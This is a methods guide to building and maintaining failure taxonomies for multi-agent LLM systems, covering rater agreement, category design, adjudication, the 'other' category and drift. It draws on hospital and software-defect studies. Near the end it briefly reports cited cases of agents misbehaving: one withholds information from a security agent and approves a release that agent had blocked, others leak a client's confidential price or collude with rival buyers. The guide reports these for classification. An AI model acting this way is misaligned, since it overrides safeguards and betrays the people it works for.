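Merging two categories can lower kappa because it also makes chance agreement more likely. Kappa rises only if the merged pair accounts for a larger share of the actual disagreements than of the disagreements expected by chance. X and Y account for half of the actual disagreements (10 of 20) and 43% of the expected ones, so merging them raises kappa. X and Z account for 25% of the actual disagreements and 29% of the expected ones, so merging them lowers it. Reviewers confuse X and Z slightly less often than they would if they labelled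 at random, so the boundary between the two already works.

Merging X and Y gains little compared with the detail it loses. On 70 traces, at least one reviewer chose X or Y and none chose Z. After the merger, the labels on those traces no longer show whether reviewers chose X or Y, even though the reviewers had agreed on 60 of them.

El Emam and Wieczorek's merger of "assignment" and "data" brought a larger gain in one of their two sets of software defects. In their codebook, the description of "assignment" begins with "declaration" and the description of "data" ends with "declarations", so an inspector who found a faulty declaration could reasonably have chosen either.

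El Emam and Wieczorek recommend either merging the two types or refining "data" to distinguish it more clearly from "assignment". Trying the refinement first is probably better. One exclusion line specifying where faulty declarations belong might have removed much of the confusion and kept both types. If a new round of labelling shows no improvement, the team can still merge the types without rereading anything, whereas separating merged labels later means going back to every trace.

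Merging two categories removes only the boundary between them. SymFail's "repeated or stalled progress" combines two MAST failure modes, step repetition and unawareness of when to stop, so its reviewers never had to choose between them. They still had to decide whether a run showed either one, and they disagreed about that. "Unresolved runtime condition" is also a merger and scored 0.72, so merging isn't necessarily harmful, but it doesn't fix an unclear threshold for when a category applies.

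### Splitting a broad category

Mikkelsen and colleagues came to the opposite recommendation, that the most common categories should be split or defined more strictly. They were testing a Danish version of the World Health Organization's patient-safety classification, with 29 incident types. The managers could give a report as many types as they liked and used 2.5 on average, but for a typical report the whole group used about nine. Mean kappa across the reports was 0.51. The scores for individual types varied enormously:

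| Incident type | Reports to which at least one manager gave it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and organization | 97% | 0.31 |
| Professional communication and documentation | 90% | 0.27 |
| Treatment, intervention or monitoring | 79% | 0.38 |
| Medication | 26% | 0.83 |
| Fall | 7% | 0.94 |

Almost any hospital incident involves resources or organization. The managers had no clear threshold for how important such a factor had to be before they recorded it, so each presumably set their own. It is much easier to tell whether a patient fell. The researchers also note that if someone applies a type to nearly every report, it hardly helps to tell reports apart.

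The study found a strong link between how common a type was and how low its agreement was, but its measure of "common" exaggerates that link. A type counted as present if even one of up to 33 people chose it, so stray labels made vague types look common while also lowering their agreement. The link doesn't show that common categories must be unreliable, since "Medication" came up in a quarter of the reports and still scored 0.83 for agreement.

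After the test, the Danish team split "resources and organization" and "professional communication and documentation" into more specific subtypes. The study doesn't report how well people agreed on these subtypes. Splitting a category can reduce agreement if the subtypes are as vague as the original, because reviewers then have more labels to confuse.

In an agent taxonomy, "no or incomplete verification" might be worth splitting. One reviewer may use it for a coding agent that never ran the tests, another for an agent that ran them and ignored a failure, and a third for any agent that could have checked more. The first two would make good separate categories because the trace shows whether they happened. The third needs a written standard for how much checking is enough, or it will get the same kind of stray labels as "resources and organization".

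The Danish advice and El Emam and Wieczorek's merger are compatible because they address different patterns of disagreement. If reviewers mostly disagree over which of two categories applies, the definitions probably overlap, and the team should clarify or merge them. If reviewers disagree about whether a category applies at all, or replace it with many different labels, it is probably too broad. SymFail's repetition category looks more like the second case. Splitting it into "repeated an action" and "made no progress" would at least let reviewers agree on whether an action was repeated, which they can see.

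### Training with examples

The Danish managers had little preparation. They received a short guide by e-mail and had a week to return their answers. The guide gave a definition and an example for each type, plus two fully worked cases. Most of the managers were very experienced in classifying incidents under an earlier system, but those who rated themselves as more experienced did not agree any better.

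Two other hospital studies based on the same WHO classification reached a kappa of 0.73. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals Using Incident-Reporting Systems*, one researcher classified 300 reports and discussed the results with a colleague until they agreed, before classifying the rest. In *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*, which examined staff reports from eight Australian hospitals, the coders met several times early on with two experts in the classification. The preparation probably helped, but agreement was also easier to reach because each study compared only two people, and only on the main type of each report, while the Danish figure covers every label from a large group.

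In *OpenCBS* (Lee, Henley and colleagues, 2022), a study of COBOL defects, agreement rose over three rounds of practice. The team collected 392 forum posts about faulty programs and judged whether each was relevant and whether they could reproduce the fault. They independently coded a tenth of the posts, discussed their disagreements, and repeated this twice with new posts. Kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.67 and then 0.92. Because the posts were new each time, the reviewers couldn't have simply remembered the answers, but, as with MAST, the people tested were the ones who had held the discussions. The labels were also simpler than failure categories. When the team later assigned ODC defect types to the 43 posts it kept, it reported only that everyone agreed after discussion, not how much they had agreed beforehand.

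Falessi and Cantone (2006), in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, looked more closely at what makes training work. They gave 112 second-year students six hours of lectures on ODC defect types, with at least two worked examples of each type. The students then had up to three hours to classify 24 defects, each planted in a separate short piece of code. Only some of the defects closely resembled the lecture examples.

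The share of students who chose the most popular label for a defect was 54% for defects unlike any example in the lectures and 89% for those with at least two similar examples. The chance that two students would choose different labels fell from about 60% to 17%. All the students had learned the same definitions, so the definitions alone were evidently not enough for labeling unfamiliar defects consistently.

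The familiar defects may have been easier, since the experiment compares defects rather than groups of students with different training. The study also had no reference answers, so the most popular label may have been wrong. Still, the difference is large and suggests that a codebook should give each category several examples that look quite different. For "repeated step", these might include a duplicate booking, a reworded question and a search that keeps returning the same page.

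The students were also poor at noticing when they might be wrong. They could leave a defect unlabelled or give it two labels if they were unsure, but on average 97% gave exactly one. They chose a single label that differed from the most popular one about ten times as often as they left a defect unlabelled or gave it two labels. A team that double-checks only the traces its reviewers mark as uncertain would therefore miss most disagreements, at least with beginners, so checking a random sample is safer.

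Agreement can be low even among people who know the field. In *Categorizing Defects in Infrastructure as Code*, Rahman, Elder and colleagues had 89 raters sort 12,875 descriptions of changes to scripts that set up and maintain servers automatically. The categories were the eight ODC types, "other" and "no defect". The raters had the original ODC paper and two other reference documents, but the study describes no practice rounds. Kappa was between 0.21 and 0.23 for each of the four organisations' scripts.

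Groups of 32 and 54 students labelled the changes from two of the organisations, while two of the researchers labelled each of the remaining sets. The scores were practically the same, so the number of raters was not the problem. A more likely cause is the material, because the raters saw only the developers' messages and any linked bug summaries. Some of these consisted only of "minor fixes", and a reviewer can't work out the kind of defect from that under any decision rule. Before rewriting a definition, a team should check whether the traces contain the information needed to apply it.

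### Votes, discussion and adjudication

Reviewers will still disagree on some traces however good the codebook is, and a team that wants one label per trace has to settle those disagreements. The team can take a majority vote, have the reviewers talk until they agree, or have another person, the adjudicator, decide.

In SymFail, a fourth annotator adjudicated every run after reading the full trace and the three reviewers' labels and evidence, and could change anything. The table compares the final labels with the reviewers' original ones. Two sets of labels count as identical only if they have the same categories, primary category and step.

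| Reviewers' labels | Runs | Adjudicator kept the unanimous or majority version | Adjudicator kept one reviewer's version | Adjudicator wrote a new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three identical | 210 | 187 | – | 23 |
| Two identical | 214 | 124 | 48 | 42 |
| All different | 112 | – | 77 | 35 |

A majority vote on the complete set of labels would have left 112 runs undecided. The adjudicator overruled the majority in 113 of the 424 runs that had one, including 23 on which the reviewers had been unanimous. In 16 runs, the adjudicator removed a "task-constraint violation" label that all three reviewers had applied.

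Voting on each part separately would leave fewer ties, but it could produce a combination no reviewer chose. For example, the primary category two reviewers picked could be attached to a step where neither of them saw that problem.

The choice of method matters most for the category on which the reviewers agreed least. In the final labels, 288 of the 536 runs (54%) have "repeated or stalled progress", including 86 for which none of the three reviewers had proposed it. Based on the published figures, a majority vote would have given this label to about 100 runs at most, or fewer than one in five. A developer working from the final labels would probably treat repetition as one of the main problems, even though it would be the least common of the four under a majority vote.

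It isn't clear which count is closer to the truth. In multi-label coding, reviewers easily overlook a category after they have found two others, and a vote can't restore a label that everyone missed. The adjudicator started from three sets of notes and could concentrate on the gaps. But the adjudicator may also have been much quicker to label something as repetition than the reviewers were. The study had only one adjudicator, so it can't separate these explanations. A second adjudicator working independently on 50 of the runs would have provided some evidence.

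Discussion is slower, but it is the only one of the three methods that requires reviewers to explain their reasons to each other. It can reveal that they agree about the events and differ only over a word in the codebook. In the study by McFadzean and colleagues, coders met every week to discuss disagreements and new themes, which let them correct a misunderstanding before it affected thousands of reports. However, a confident or senior reviewer can win a discussion without being right, and readers can't tell from the final labels whether this happened.

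A team can combine these methods. The reviewers first compare the passages they quoted, which resolves simple oversights. An adjudicator decides the remaining cases and, for each one, adds a line to the codebook or names the existing line that settles it. Somebody then has to recheck earlier traces that the new line affects. The team should also keep the original labels, because agreement has to be calculated from them. SymFail released its original labels, so others can check what the adjudicator changed.

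### One expert for every label

A small team may not need several reviewers. If one person who knows the product and its users decides every label, there are no disagreements to settle, and the same threshold for repetition applies throughout. An expert can also recognise failures that a general reviewer would miss. For example, an AI travel agent's itinerary may look fine to a programmer, but someone who has worked in travel would see that the connection is too short.

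Double labelling can also take a lot of time and still leave many labels unsettled. For the largest of Rahman and colleagues' four sets, two people spent a combined 210 hours labelling 7,808 descriptions and disagreed on 59% of them. A single resolver, the paper's lead author, then decided those 4,620 cases. Across all four sets, the resolver decided 58% of the labels. A team in that position might do better to have the resolver label everything and spend the saved time on repairs.

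To check the labels from that arrangement, Rahman and colleagues sent samples of 50 per organisation to the developers who had written the original messages, and the developers agreed with 89% to 98% of them. The researchers suggest that the resolver's industry experience may have helped, but warn that the samples may have contained easy cases. The samples also mixed the resolver's decisions with labels on which both raters had already agreed, and the developers were asked only whether they accepted a label, which is much easier than choosing one.

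The main objection to relying on a single expert is that consistency then depends on one person's memory and judgement. Without a second set of labels, nobody can see which definitions are unclear, and the expert has little reason to write down rules that seem obvious. This causes harm only when the expert is away or leaves, or when there are too many traces for one person to label. If a successor reads "repeated or stalled progress" as SymFail's reviewers did rather than as its adjudicator did, the count could fall by more than half without any change in the agents.

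An expert may also favour one explanation. Someone who designed the supervisor agent might blame the phone agent for every failed login, with no colleague's labels to compare against. Expertise in the field doesn't guarantee skill in reading traces, either. A travel specialist may spot a bad flight connection but not know whether the agent, the search tool or the airline's data caused it.

Whether these objections matter depends on how the team uses the labels. One expert is probably enough for a first look at 50 failures, when the aim is to find something obvious to fix. To compare counts across months or agent versions, the team needs evidence that another person would have counted the same way.

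A team can get that evidence by having a second person label only a sample. In both hospital studies that reached 0.73, two people independently coded just part of the reports, 10% in one study and 20% in the other. An agent team could have its expert label all the traces and a colleague label a random fifth of them without seeing the expert's answers. With 300 traces, 60 would be labelled twice, which is enough to reveal a badly defined common category, though rare categories would need extra cases. The expert can still settle every disagreement, as long as each decision and its reason go into the codebook.

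## Keeping the "other" category small and informative

Some failures fit no category in the codebook. Suppose a web agent fails because a site asks visitors to prove they are human. If the codebook has no "other" category, the reviewer has to choose an existing one, perhaps "premature termination". The count for that category then includes a run that the usual fix for premature termination won't help, and nobody can find the misclassified run later without rereading the traces.

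An "other" category prevents this, but it also lets reviewers avoid hard decisions. Hospitals that sort incident reports into fixed categories have seen their "other" category grow large.

### How large "other" becomes

Gong (2011), in *Data consistency in a voluntary medical incident reporting system*, found that 25% of one year's reports from a single US university hospital carried the labels "miscellaneous" and "other". The figure, which Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2017) cite in *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*, isn't a national estimate. Hua and Gong, in *Developing a User-centered Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting System*, give a higher share for what appears to be the same year of data. After duplicates and invalid entries were removed, 958 of the 2,919 remaining reports (33%) were "miscellaneous".

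The national figures are higher still. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the Common Formats, a standard form that lists nine specific event types, such as falls and medication events, plus "other". Hospitals voluntarily send reports to patient safety organizations, which pass them on to a national database. "Other" accounted for 43.56% of reports from one such organization's members between April 2014 and May 2018, according to American Data Network's *What is Patient Safety Event Reporting?*. In the official count, from AHRQ's *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2023* (2023), "other" accounted for 1,217,623 of 2,262,668 reports up to the end of 2022, or 54%.

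The official count probably overstates how often a person who has just read a report would choose "other". AHRQ attributes much of the count to the many hospitals that kept their own reporting systems and translated the entries into the Common Formats. Some events that belonged under a specific type ended up in "other" because the local system had no matching fields. An agent team could easily create the same problem by importing old labels from a bug tracker.

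The form also asks for less detail about an "other" event than about a fall or a medication error, so "other" reports are more likely to count as complete in AHRQ's statistics. A manager who judged reporting by completeness alone would reward the least informative category.

The "other" category is even larger for causes than for event types. Among reports that named a known contributing factor, 81% gave it as "other". The chartbook ranks only the remaining factors. "Human factors" comes first with 35% of those, which is less than 7% of all reports with a known factor. A ranking of agent failures would be just as unreliable if it left out most of the runs.

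### What was in the pile

American Data Network tried to break up its "other" category in 2014 by adding 33 subcategories. The largest was another residual category, "other other", with 20.56% of the reports. "Specimens" came second with 16.03%, and the organization later made it a separate event type.

Its staff then read 500 randomly chosen "other other" reports from 2018. They concluded that 346, or 69%, belonged under a more specific type or subcategory. Seven of the 500 involved a death, and six of those belonged elsewhere, for example under delays in treatment or medication.

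Gong also reread the "miscellaneous" and "other" reports and replaced those labels with the actual incident types. The existing categories generally worked well, and some reporters had lacked the time or information to choose one. Both rereadings suggest that missing categories are only part of the reason reports end up in "other". However, people looking for a better category will usually find one, especially if they are willing to stretch a definition. American Data Network also sells reporting software, and it doesn't report how often two readers agreed on the new category.

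A single "other" label also leaves later readers to guess why reviewers used it. According to a US government website's summary of Gong's study, nearly a quarter of the reports lacked enough information to classify accurately. If these are the same reports for which Gong found real types, that description fits poorly with the finding.

Long forms give reporters a reason to avoid the specific types. In the system that Hua and Gong examined, the details page for a patient's fall had ten groups of buttons or checkboxes, four pull-down lists and four text fields, spread over two screens. A fall required more questions than any of the other seven types, including "miscellaneous". Hua and Gong built a shorter form, but they measured clicks, typing and demands on memory, so it is unclear whether reporters would have used "miscellaneous" less.

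Lack of time affects reviewers as well as report writers. Press Ganey (2025), a company that analyses hospital safety reports, puts more than 27% of incidents under "other care management". It acknowledges that the category is often a catchall because review teams have many reports and limited time.

Overlapping definitions can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues found that around 30% of reports could relate to more than one incident type. In one report, somebody had put one patient's label on another patient's specimen, which is both an identification and a documentation error. A reporter who is allowed to choose only one type could reasonably give up and choose "other".

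Adding more categories won't necessarily keep "other" small. Gong warns in *Challenges and Opportunities of Patient Safety Event Reporting* that adding subcategories without a system often creates overlaps and confuses reporters, who may then use the specific categories even less. This may partly explain why "other other" grew so large, although American Data Network did not test that explanation.

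Teams still need to read the failures filed under "other", because they can include the worst ones. American Data Network reports a death rate about three times as high for "other" incidents as for all the remaining types combined. This is partly because the reporting form puts the subcategories for emergencies and unexpected deaths under "other". Even so, a hospital that skipped the category would have missed many of its deaths. If an agent deletes a customer's database in some new way, reviewers could file that failure under "other" too.

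### Three codes instead of one

These causes need different responses, so a team should replace "other" with three codes. Each code requires a sentence of free text.

| Code | When a reviewer uses it | What the sentence must contain | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough evidence | The trace lacks something the reviewer needs in order to choose | The missing item, such as a tool's reply | Fixes the logging |
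| No category fits | The trace shows what went wrong, but every definition excludes it | The event, the nearest category and the line that excludes it | Looks for similar cases |
| Several fit equally | Two or more definitions apply and no decision rule chooses between them | The competing categories and the step where they compete | Writes a rule, or merges the categories |

Reviewers should consider the codes in this order. If the trace omits a message between agents, reviewers can't tell whether a category fits, so the first code applies. If the codebook allows several labels per trace, reviewers need the third code only for the primary category.

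The US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws in software, makes part of this distinction, with one code for weaknesses outside its list and another for insufficient information. Rahman and colleagues' raters had to classify change descriptions that read only "minor fixes", which would have fitted the second code.

The taxonomy deliberately has no code for traces that a reviewer was too rushed to classify. Each residual code requires a sentence naming the event and the nearest category, so a colleague can spot a rushed entry such as "the agent got confused", which names neither, and send the trace back. The ordinary categories should require about as much writing, such as a step number and a quotation. Otherwise, a tired reviewer will put traces that fit no category into whichever ordinary one is quickest to enter.

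### An example with 200 traces

Suppose a team labels 200 failed runs and puts 40, or 20%, in a plain "other" category. Two reviewers reread the 40 traces separately, then compare notes and reach the following result.

| What the reviewers found | Traces | Action |
|---|---|---|
| An existing category fits | 18 | Relabel them |
| No category fits: the site asked for proof that the visitor was human | 6 | Add a category |
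| No category fits: three unrelated events | 3 | Keep the code and the sentences |
| Not enough evidence: the log cut off long tool results | 5 | Store the full results from now on |
| Not enough evidence: other gaps | 2 | Keep the code and the sentences |
| Several fit equally: "information withholding" and "fail to ask for clarification" | 5 | Write a decision rule and relabel them |
| Several fit equally: another pair | 1 | Keep the code and the sentence |

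Relabelling, the new category and the new rule remove the residual code from 29 traces. The other 11, or 5.5% of the 200, keep one. Seven of those 11 lack evidence, and more work on the definitions would do little for them, so the next improvement should be to the logging.

Rereading can also change which failure to repair first. Suppose "step repetition" first had 34 traces and "no or incomplete verification" had 30. If 3 of the 18 relabelled traces go to repetition and 10 to verification, verification moves ahead, 40 to 37. The effect on a rare category can be proportionally much larger. If "information withholding" had 2 traces and gains the five disputed traces under the new rule, its count rises to 7.

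Before adding the new category, the team should search the other 160 traces for the same kind of event. A reviewer who didn't want to use "other" may have filed some of the blocked runs under "premature termination". The team also needs to record the date of the change, since earlier counts won't include the new category.

The team could reread the "other" cases after every 200 traces or once a month, whichever comes first, so that they don't accumulate unread. It could consider a new category once there are five similar cases, though five is only a convenient threshold. A failure that affects 1% of runs will appear about twice in every 200, so the team should carry unmatched cases over to the next rereading instead of restarting the count.

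Cases grouped into a new category should share a likely repair, not just similar wording, and the draft definition should state how they differ from the nearest existing category. Very serious failures need no minimum number of cases, because one deleted database may justify a category while the team works on preventing another.

At a much larger scale, people can't reread every report. AHRQ's *NPSD Data Spotlights* describes using AI to search the free text of 57,234 randomly chosen "other" reports for common themes. This was possible only because the reports contained free text as well as the "other" label.

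### Describing failures before seeing the list

The three codes depend on reviewers noticing when a case doesn't fit. Someone who has used a list for months tends to see failures in terms of its categories and may miss a poor fit. One way to avoid this is to have people describe failures before they see the list.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds and then settle on an answer. Its taxonomy, built from 3,211 failed discussions, has six broad categories with more specific labels beneath them. For example, the "consensus/decision" category includes "premature consensus", where the agents agree too early.

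The researchers drew 200 failed discussions at random and gave each to three annotators, who wrote down what had gone wrong without seeing the taxonomy. The researchers then mapped these descriptions to the taxonomy's labels. A specific label fitted 93.4% of the errors described, and a broad category fitted 98.1%.

In the second part of the test, the annotators saw the taxonomy and gave each discussion every label that applied. On average, their sets of labels overlapped by 0.73 for specific labels and 0.82 for broad categories. This is the proportional overlap described earlier, which doesn't correct for chance. Chance agreement is high for the broad categories because some of them apply to nearly every failed discussion. If two people assigned these categories at random, at roughly the rates the study gives for failed discussions, their overlap would be above 0.5.

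Coverage and agreement measure different things. The 93.4% coverage means that most of the problems people noticed fit somewhere in the taxonomy, but the 0.73 agreement means that annotators who could see all the categories still differed fairly often about which ones to use.

Pitre and colleagues also calculated coverage automatically and got a perfect 1.000. The calculation checked whether the cases under each broad category also fell under at least one of its more specific labels. It used the taxonomy's own assignments, so it could not detect failures the taxonomy had left out. The blind descriptions revealed some because the people writing them had not yet seen the labels.

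The blind test also doesn't show how well the taxonomy would cover a new system, because the 200 discussions apparently came from the same collection the researchers used to build it. Pitre and colleagues expect further kinds of failure in agents that develop software or work mainly through files and tools. The result also depends on how loosely someone matches the descriptions to labels, since a vague description such as "they didn't listen to each other" could fit several.

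A small team can run a similar test on 50 traces. Two people who have never seen the codebook describe the failures. Two others then separately map each description to a category, with "fits only by stretching the definition" as an option. If 8 of 120 descriptions fit no category, the gap is about 7%, with a 95% interval at least as wide as 3% to 13%. The eight descriptions are probably more useful than the percentage because they are a first draft of the missing categories.

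### Vague categories that take everything

A small "other" category doesn't prove that the rest of the list is good. For example, a taxonomy with the single category "the agent made a mistake" would be useless, but it would never need "other".

The broad category "recovery/correction" in Pitre and colleagues' taxonomy comes close to this problem because it applies to 94.9% of the failed discussions. Any group that ends with a wrong answer has in some sense failed to correct itself, so the category fits almost any failure. That probably explains some of the 98.1% coverage. The category does distinguish failure from success, since it appeared in only 37% of a sample of successful discussions, but it can't help a developer decide which failed discussions to work on first.

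The specific labels are more useful, but a team should report coverage for both the specific labels and the broad categories, because about 4.7% of the described errors fitted a broad category but no specific label. In a codebook with only the six broad categories, those errors would have counted as covered.

While building the taxonomy, Pitre and colleagues used separate steps to find missing categories and split oversized ones. Language models wrote short tags for each failure and left a tag unmapped if it didn't fit an existing label well. Software grouped the unmapped tags by similarity, and a model then decided whether each group belonged under an existing label, needed a new one or should stay unmapped. They also divided any specific label that had collected more than 600 distinct tags, including "premature consensus".

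A category may be large because the failure is common or because reviewers are using it as a second "other". To tell which, a team can draw 20 traces from the largest category and group them by the repair each would need. If most need the same repair, the category can stay as it is. If they need four or five unrelated repairs, the category's traces belong in the next rereading.

A target such as "keep 'other' below 5%" can do harm, because reviewers can quickly meet it by moving failures that don't fit any category into the vaguest one on the list, where nobody will look for them.

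## How categories change meaning over time

Suppose "no or incomplete verification" accounts for 10% of a team's failed runs in January and 18% in July. The agents may have started skipping more checks, the reviewers may have become stricter about how much checking is enough, or someone may have expanded the definition to include agents that run the tests and ignore the result. The rise would look the same in each case, but only the first would be a reason to fix the agents.

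Category drift, as researchers sometimes call it, is a change in what reviewers put under a category whose name stays the same. A team can usually find the cause of the drift, but only if it has kept its old traces, labels and definitions.

### Reviewers change their reading

People revise their standards as they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs while setting up automatic checks for them. The participants added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing ones, which the researchers called "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are.

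Reviewers' standards can change as they read more traces. This is useful while a team is still deriving its categories, but it becomes a problem once the counts matter, because reviewers then judge trace 10 and trace 200 by different standards. A reviewer who has read many runs of a coding agent might notice that its tests rarely catch anything and begin to expect the agent to try out the program as well. The count of verification failures then rises although nobody has changed the codebook, and the reviewer may not realize that their standard has shifted.

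People can also come to read a category differently when a taxonomy passes to users who never met its developers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses MAST to describe agent teams that make forecasts. In one case, agents that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. No MAST mode fitted cleanly, so the paper used the nearest one, "information withholding", but glossed it as "state desynchronization". A reviewer who learned the label from that gloss would apply it to agents that share everything they know but still understand the task differently.

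*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes MAST's first group as including poor task routing and competition for resources, but neither appears in the group's five failure modes. The description sounds plausible because the group's name refers to system design, which is a good reason to give reviewers the definitions instead of a summary.

### What changed between two versions of MAST

MAST's history shows how rewriting a definition can make old labels unusable. The March 2025 version by Cemri and colleagues includes a diagram with an older draft of 15 failure modes. The draft had separate modes for "weak verification" and "no or incorrect verification", while the published list has "no or incomplete verification" and "incorrect verification". Agents that checked nothing were therefore grouped with those that checked incorrectly in the draft, but with those that checked too little in the published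 list. Converting the old counts into the new ones would require rereading the traces.

The code numbers changed too. In the draft, 1.2 stood for an agent that doesn't know when to stop, but in the published list it stands for "disobey role specification". The March list of definitions also gives the number 3.3 to two different modes. A spreadsheet that stores only "1.2" or "3.3" is therefore ambiguous.

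The published share of labels in each failure group changed between the March and April versions of the paper by Cemri and colleagues. System design rose from 37% to 42%, misalignment between agents rose from 31% to 37%, and verification fell from 31% to 21%. The April version also reprints the March shares in a diagram of the method, so both sets of figures appear in the same paper.

The definitions can't explain this shift, because all 14 failure modes kept the same definitions, word for word, and stayed in the same groups. Two groups got shorter names, with "specification and system design failures" becoming "specification issues". Group names are still a poor guide to content across versions. In the workshop paper by Pan and colleagues, the specification group's name included the word "misalignment".

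The March and April shares come from different sets of traces, 151 from five systems in March and more than 200 from seven in April. On a benchmark with the same name, MetaGPT's success rate also fell from 66% to 40% and ChatDev's rose from 25% to 33%, so the researchers presumably reran or rescored at least some tasks.

However, extra traces alone can't explain the new shares. The March percentages fit a total of 382 labels and the April percentages fit 601, so we can calculate the counts.

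| Failure mode | Labels in March | Labels in April | Share in March | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information withholding | 23 | 10 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | 8 | 70 | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Ignored other agent's input | 18 | 1 | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Step repetition | 44 | 103 | 11.5% | 17.1% |
| All three verification modes | 120 | 128 | 31.4% | 21.3% |

Between March and April, five of the 14 modes lost labels, 52 in all. "Ignored other agent's input" fell from 18 labels to one. If Cemri and colleagues had kept the March traces and their labels and only added more, that mode would still have at least 18 labels, or 3% of the April total. They must therefore have relabelled old traces, replaced some of them, or both.

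The correlations between modes suggest that relabelling played a part. In March, "conversation reset" and "information withholding" had a correlation of 0.95, which, given the counts, implies that all 21 runs with the first label also had the second. Seven of the eight runs labelled "fail to ask for clarification" also had "information withholding". The language model that assigned most of the labels apparently tended to apply several modes to the same runs. In the later data, the highest correlation between any two modes was 0.63. This isn't conclusive, because new traces could also have lowered the correlations.

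The effect is largest for the two labels that could both apply to the login run. In March, withholding was almost three times as common as failing to ask, but in April it was only one-seventh as common. A developer would have worked on reducing withholding after reading the March version, but on getting agents to ask after reading the April version.

Verification's share of labels fell by ten percentage points even though the number of verification labels rose slightly, because the other groups grew much faster. Shares have to add up to 100%, so fixing one type of failure raises the shares of all the others, even if their counts stay the same. Teams that compare periods should also count failures per 100 runs attempted.

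### Agents begin to fail differently

A change in the agents or their tasks can alter failure counts even when the reviewers and definitions stay the same. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work for different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. Each agent ran on its own isolated system with private documents and instructions, and could reach the others only by message. The study derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs.

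One failure category is filing the final result before a colleague has replied, which has been matched to MAST's "premature termination". It became more common as teams grew, because a lead agent with more colleagues has more requests outstanding. A developer who enlarged a team from two agents to five would probably see a real rise in this category.

Lead agents often ignored the directory of available colleagues unless the task named the documents those colleagues held. A team that made its task descriptions less explicit might therefore see more failures to ask, even if its agents stayed the same.

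Some changes in the setting also make the old categories fit badly. Shekkizhar and colleagues matched each of their modes to the nearest one in MAST:

| Relation to MAST | Modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs in both settings | 5 | Not rechecking a colleague's claim |
| More acute between separate parties | 6 | Never contacting an agent that holds needed material |
| Changes meaning | 2 | Disclosing private information |
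| No equivalent in MAST | 7 | Colluding with other buyers |

Modes that change meaning are the most awkward. In one lease negotiation, the seller's agent had been instructed to keep private the lowest price its client would have accepted, $350,000, but included it when confirming the agreed terms. The nearest MAST mode is "information withholding", but the agent's failure was disclosing information.

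Withholding information can still be a failure in the same setting. In a software release, one agent refused to tell a security agent whether the build contained a suspect package, then approved the release even though the security agent had blocked it. A reviewer can't classify either case without knowing whom the agent works for and what it was allowed to share. If a team moved its agents from internal work to negotiation and kept MAST's definition, the withholding count would rise partly because agents were behaving correctly.

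Three MAST modes have no counterpart in the new taxonomy: step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that these modes presuppose a shared process and do not arise when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong for step repetition, since they describe agents that kept asking colleagues for a record after hearing that it was unavailable, and teams that went round in circles without ever submitting a result. They filed this behaviour under "delegation without integration", which they match to the MAST mode of ignoring another agent's input.

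They also included only failures that come from the separation between agents, and left out general weaknesses of the models. So step repetition may be absent as much because of the codebook's scope as because of how the agents behaved. Two more MAST modes, "task derailment" and "unaware of termination conditions", don't appear in the comparison. To find out whether agents in this setting really repeat steps less often, someone would have to apply MAST's definition to the new traces.

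### Adding categories, or deciding not to

Chillarege and colleagues expanded ODC from five defect types to eight without changing what the old types meant. The expansion fits their condition that the types cover the whole development process. Keeping the old definitions makes earlier data easier to use but doesn't guarantee comparable counts. If programmers had been filing version-control mistakes under an existing type because no better one existed, that type's count would drop once a more suitable type was added. Only defects that previously had no label, or a residual one, can move to a new type without affecting the other types.

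During the pandemic, a British patient-safety group considered adding categories to the PISA classification but added none. The classification covers what happened, why, and what harm followed. Researchers at Cardiff University had developed it from 13,600 reports and then refined it for nine years. When no code fits, coders write a note, and the group discusses whether to add a code or widen an existing definition.

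*Analysis of applying a patient safety taxonomy* (Purchase, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) applied PISA to incidents that British patients and French family doctors had reported during the first wave of COVID-19. The researchers drafted possible new codes, including "service unavailable due to COVID-19" and "patient fearful of attending healthcare service". The World Health Organization had already set a precedent by activating emergency codes for the disease in its classification of diagnoses.

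A panel of experts decided that the existing codes were enough for reports related to the pandemic. One French report described a patient who was vomiting blood and died after a daughter, afraid of infection, did not take the patient to hospital. The coders recorded a delayed diagnosis, with an environmental hazard and the family's behaviour as contributing factors. The panel thought a report's date could link it to the pandemic. It also noted that some of the problems had probably existed before the pandemic and had only now become visible.

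Agent teams can use the same approach when they adopt a new model. They can record the agent's version in a separate field and compare any category before and after the update, rather than add a category called "failure after the model update", which would mix unrelated problems.

But PISA's "environmental hazard" code kept its name and definition while its contents changed. The code covered 26% of the incidents that patients reported, and it now included being unable to keep a safe distance from other people, which hardly anyone would have reported as a hazard in 2019. Someone comparing the two years would therefore still have to read the reports. The decision to keep PISA stable was also not fully independent, because it came out of a 90-minute discussion among eight people, at least three of whom had helped to develop PISA.

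### Controls that separate the three sources

A team can tell the sources of a change in meaning apart by changing one thing at a time. This takes some preparation, because nobody can recreate an old codebook or an old reviewer's habits afterwards.

1. Set aside a fixed set of about 60 traces, with extra cases of rare categories and some near misses. Keep the original labels, and leave these traces out of training sessions.
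2. Have reviewers recode the set every three months without seeing the earlier labels. Mix the traces in with new ones and remove dates and version names, so that reviewers don't recognise them as old.
3. Give the set to every new reviewer before their labels count, and compare the results with those of the existing reviewers, category by category. An update to a model that acts as a reviewer calls for the same test.
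4. Number each version of the codebook, and store the version, the reviewer and the date with every label. Never reuse the number of a retired category.
5. Write a mapping whenever the codebook changes, stating for each old category whether it is unchanged, renamed, merged, split or retired.
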